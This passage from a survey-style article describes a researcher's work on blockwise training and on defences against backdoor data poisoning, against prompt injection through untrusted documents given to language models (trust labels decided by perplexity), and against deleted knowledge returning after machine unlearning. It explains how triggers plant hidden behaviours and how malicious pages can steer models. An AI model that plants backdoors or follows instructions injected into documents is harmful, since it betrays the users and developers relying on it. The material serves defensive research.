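Siddiqui and his co-authors had also suggested training blocks to fill in hidden parts of an image. *BIM* (2023) soon applied this idea to still images, and *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (Römer and Dickscheid, 2026) applied it to video. The smaller blockwise video network came within 2 percentage points of the accuracy of end-to-end training, and the larger one came within 4. Training the blocks one after another worked about as well as training them together, unlike in the 2023 paper. However, each block needed its own network to reconstruct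 the video, so memory use could rise instead of falling.

The trade-off is clearer in language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 125 million and 400 million weights in two or four blocks, each learning to predict the next token. For the larger model, their best design raised the loss from 2.418 to 2.445 with two blocks and to 2.480 with four. Later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions, much as Siddiqui's team had seen when early blocks specialised too soon. Splitting the larger model into four blocks roughly halved the memory each machine needed, which could help groups that train a model across many small machines. But the best four-block design needed 48% more computation.

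## Defences against poisoned data, untrusted inputs and incomplete deletion

Much of Siddiqui's recent work is about security. He and his co-authors have tried to stop tampered training data from corrupting models and untrusted documents from steering them. They have also tested whether engineers can actually delete what a model learned from particular examples.

### Several backdoors at once

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a network might classify ordinary road signs correctly but label any sign with a small sticker in the corner as "speed limit 80". Normal testing would miss this because the test images have no sticker.

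Researchers usually test defences against one backdoor at a time, but developers collect training images from across the web, where several attackers may be active. Neel Alex, Siddiqui and two co-authors planted up to seven backdoors in the same network for *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. Siddiqui and Krueger had the idea of studying several attacks together. Alex and Siddiqui devised the paper's defence, and Alex ran all the final experiments.

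On a dataset of German road signs, an existing defence called Neural Cleanse cut the average success rate of single backdoors from 74% to 10%. It had no effect against six backdoors at once, which worked 89% of the time. Neural Cleanse estimates how small a change to an image can make the network choose each class, and looks for a class that needs an unusually small one. The team argues that it failed because small changes stop being unusual when attackers target many classes. This explanation fits the datasets with ten classes better than the road signs, which have 43. Backdoors can also reinforce each other. On the road signs, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time by itself and 93% of the time alongside the other five.

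The new defence, BaDLoss, adapts MAP-D, the loss-curve method from *Metadata Archaeology*. An engineer mixes 250 images known to be clean into the training data and records loss curves while training a network for 30% of the usual time. BaDLoss scores each image by how far its loss curve is from the 50 most similar clean curves. The engineer then discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. BaDLoss can catch both poisoned images that networks learn unusually fast and those they learn unusually slowly, whereas some earlier defences assumed the first pattern and others the second.

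| Dataset | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, BaDLoss | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| Road signs | 89.24% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 72.81% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |
| ImageNet | 88.57% | 15.61% | 57.99% | 54.49% |

Attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 63% of the time on average against the eight existing defences that the team tested. BaDLoss is clearly better on average, but it failed in some cases, including one road-sign backdoor that still worked 49% of the time. In a separate comparison with the same settings, the CIFAR-10 figure was 11.35%, so the results probably vary between runs.

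The defence also discards many clean images. It removes 40% of the data, but only 8% to 10% of the images in the three smaller datasets were poisoned. Among the road signs, it rejected about a quarter of the clean images in the most common classes and more than half in the rarest. MAP-D had the same difficulty telling unusual examples from faulty ones. An attacker who knew about BaDLoss could try to design poisoned images with ordinary loss curves. The team expected this to take a lot of resources but did not test it.

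### Trust labels for a language model's inputs

Language models often receive web pages, emails and other documents along with a user's question. The model processes all of this as text, so it can follow instructions contained in a malicious page.

One response draws on information-flow tracking, an older security technique that labels each piece of data, for example as "trusted" or "untrusted", and restricts what can happen to data with each label. Software using it might refuse to pass untrusted text to a tool that runs commands. An output normally gets the strictest label among its inputs. This rule is too cautious for language models, because one untrusted page among twenty makes the whole answer untrusted, even if the model didn't need that page. As answers become inputs to further steps, more and more data gets the strictest label.

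In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui and colleagues, eight of them at Microsoft, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. In one example, a user wants to know the population of New York City. A search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer should count as trusted.

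The system first generates an answer from both pages. It then measures how well the trusted page alone supports that answer, using perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer y of n tokens and a set of documents D,

perplexity(y | D) = [p(y₁ | D) · p(y₂ | D, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | D, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

The answer qualifies for the better label if

perplexity(y | trusted documents) − perplexity(y | all documents) ≤ λ

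Suppose the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.8 with both pages and 0.75 with the trusted page alone. Perplexity rises by about 0.08, from 1.25 to 1.33, which is within the limit of 0.2 the team used in its tests with simulated assistants. If only the untrusted page contained the answer, the probabilities might drop to 0.1 without it, and perplexity would rise to 10.

When the answer qualifies, the system generates a new one from the trusted documents alone and returns that. Even if the influence estimate is wrong, the model writes the returned answer without seeing the untrusted page, so instructions hidden there cannot affect that answer. This guarantee depends on the original labels being correct.

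The researchers wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, emails or a calendar. A better label was possible in 20 of them. The method found it in 17 of those cases with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and in 19 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Asking the models which documents had mattered worked in 9 cases with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. In a harder test with 14 documents per question, each with its own label, the method identified exactly the right combinations 86% of the time, compared with 13% for asking the larger model.

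It did less well on news articles, where the smaller model found the better label for 57% of the questions that allowed one, and the larger model for 39%. In 23% of the cases where the smaller model relaxed a label, it left out a document that the correct answer needed. The new answer was still safe but could be less complete.

The conversations are the most realistic test, but 20 cases are too few to give a precise success rate. The best value of λ also differed between datasets, so engineers would have to tune it. As the team pointed out, a developer who knows from the start that an answer must be trusted can retrieve only trusted documents. The method is useful when nobody yet knows how the answer will be used, as with an email that someone may later forward. Researchers are still working on the problem of overly strict labels. *GIF* (2026), a project from DAPLab at Columbia University,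 also tries to solve it by measuring how strongly parts of the input influence the output.

### Deleted examples that come back

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples, called the forget set. A person might want their photographs removed for privacy, or a developer might want to remove dangerous knowledge. The reliable way is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, called the retain set. That takes too long for large models, so researchers have developed faster methods that adjust the existing model until its accuracy on the forget set falls to about what retraining would give.

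Other researchers had found that knowledge apparently removed from language models can return after a little further training, even on seemingly unrelated text. This is hard to interpret because a deleted fact may be inferable from others that remain in the model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues therefore studied small image classifiers, which they could retrain from scratch for comparison. Three of his co-authors were at Google DeepMind, including Michael Mozer, who had helped develop the consistency scores used in *Metadata Archaeology*.

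Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a small image network, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set contained 500 atypical images, drawn either from the airplane class alone or from every class. The images had to be atypical because even a network retrained without typical images gets nearly all of them right. The researchers trained the original network for 300 epochs, applied each unlearning method for 100 epochs, and then usually trained the network for another 10 on the retain set.

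After unlearning, accuracy on the airplane forget set was near 50% for several methods, about the same as for a network retrained from scratch. Further training on the retain set alone, without the deleted images, then raised it to nearly 100%. The same training left the retrained network just under 50%, so the recovery must have come from information that survived in the unlearned networks' weights. When the forget set covered all classes, the retrained network scored much lower, and many unlearned networks again rose to nearly 100%.

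The most vulnerable methods included SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones, and Circuit Breakers, which does the same to the network's internal representations. TAR, which other researchers had designed to prevent this kind of recovery in language models, added no protection.

A membership-inference test, a common privacy check, would not have revealed the problem. In this test, an auditor tries to tell from the model's loss on an image whether that image was in the training data, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained network, so SCRUB appeared to have worked. The team used a simple version of the test, and a more sophisticated version might do better.

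Further training on unfamiliar test images restored less of the lost accuracy than training on the retain set. An outside attacker would therefore need the model's weights and, ideally, much of its original training data. The developer already has both and could accidentally undo a deletion during a routine update.

### Two ways to spot incomplete deletion

Siddiqui and his co-authors suspected that the vulnerable methods had not changed the weights enough. They first measured the distance between the original weights θₒ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

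‖θᵤ − θₒ‖₂ = √[Σᵢ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θₒ,ᵢ)²]

SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling, which assigns random labels to the forget-set images, all moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that moved them further generally resisted recovery better.

The second diagnostic, linear mode connectivity, examines the networks that lie between the two. The researchers mixed the weights in different proportions,

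θ(α) = (1 − α)θₒ + αθᵤ

and measured accuracy as α went from 0, the original network, to 1, the unlearned one. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, there is a barrier. They found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, but none between the original and SCRUB's. The likely explanation is that SCRUB makes a small adjustment that hides what the network learned, and a little training reverses it.

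Distance was the better predictor, but neither measure can prove that a deletion worked. Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way and create a barrier without changing any output or removing anything the network learned.

### Pushing the weights further away

The team tried three ways to move the network further from its starting point. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage.

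Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. With L_R for the loss on the retain set and β for a positive number that sets how much distance counts, training minimises

L_R(θ) − β‖θ − θₒ‖₂

Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) tries to create a loss barrier between a network's original weights and its new ones. It keeps the new network's loss low on the retain set while raising the loss, on both the retain and forget sets, of the network halfway between the original and new weights.

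Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted recovery much better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. CBFT did less well, probably because it creates a barrier without moving the weights far. The next table compares Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting, an existing method that trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. "Before" and "after" refer to the further training on the retain set.

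| Method and epochs of unlearning | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Test set, before | Test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 1 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 93.79% | 93.71% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% | 88.23% | 92.80% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 43.50% | 61.07% | 84.49% | 90.14% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 45.75% | 58.59% | 85.97% | 89.64% |

The first row shows a network that has hardly changed, so its test accuracy of about 94% is a fair estimate of the original's. Compared with that, Weight Distortion lowers accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points at first, and the gap narrows to about 4 after further training. The most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy, and some of the deleted information still came back.

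Weight Distortion's main advantage is speed. Unlearning for 100 epochs took about two and a half hours, while training the original network took three, so unlearning for that long saves little time over retraining from scratch. After one epoch, Weight Distortion had already achieved most of its effect, while Catastrophic Forgetting had achieved nothing.

The remedies were less consistent in other settings. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable on ResNet-34, a network with almost twice as many weights, though the team had reused its ResNet-18 settings without tuning them. On Imagenette, the network treated with Weight Dist Reg still classified 84% of the forget set correctly right after unlearning, compared with 68% for the retrained network. CBFT, the weakest of the three on CIFAR-10, did well on CIFAR-100. The finding that deleted examples can return is therefore much better supported than any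 ranking of the remedies.

The team also did not test language models. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while large language models have many billions. All three remedies also rely on the retain set to keep the network accurate, and for a language model that set could be most of the training corpus. Storing the weights less precisely can bring back deleted knowledge in language models, but it did not do so in these classifiers.

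Later work also addresses relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly mixes a network's weights with random ones, which resembles Weight Distortion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) examines relearning after whole classes, rather than single examples, have been unlearned.

### Open problems in AI safety

The research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers all three subjects. It describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions. Krueger is the last author, and Siddiqui is not an author.

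They asked whether engineers could give language models dependable privilege levels, so that instructions hidden in a document could never override the developer's. They also asked whether people could build secure systems around models that remain easy to manipulate. The work on trust labels attempts to build such a system. It keeps untrusted documents away from the model when an answer needs to count as trusted, but the model itself remains as easy to fool as before. If the only source is untrusted, the answer stays untrusted too.

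On unlearning, Anwar and colleagues wanted methods that precisely remove knowledge from a language model and withstand later attempts to restore it. *From Dormant to Deleted* is a clear test of the second requirement, which several popular methods failed. The results also fit an explanation that Anwar and colleagues discuss for why models are so resistant to forgetting, which is that further training tends to leave a network in the region of weight space where its first training put it. They cautioned that the evidence for this came from vision models and fairly small language models, and Siddiqui's experiments add more evidence of the same kind.

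The agenda's question about backdoors is how to detect and then unlearn them in trained language models. BaDLoss addresses an easier problem, since it needs the training data and has only been tried on image classifiers. Further training could also bring back an unlearned backdoor if backdoors behave like the deleted airplanes in *From Dormant to Deleted*, but that paper did not test backdoors.
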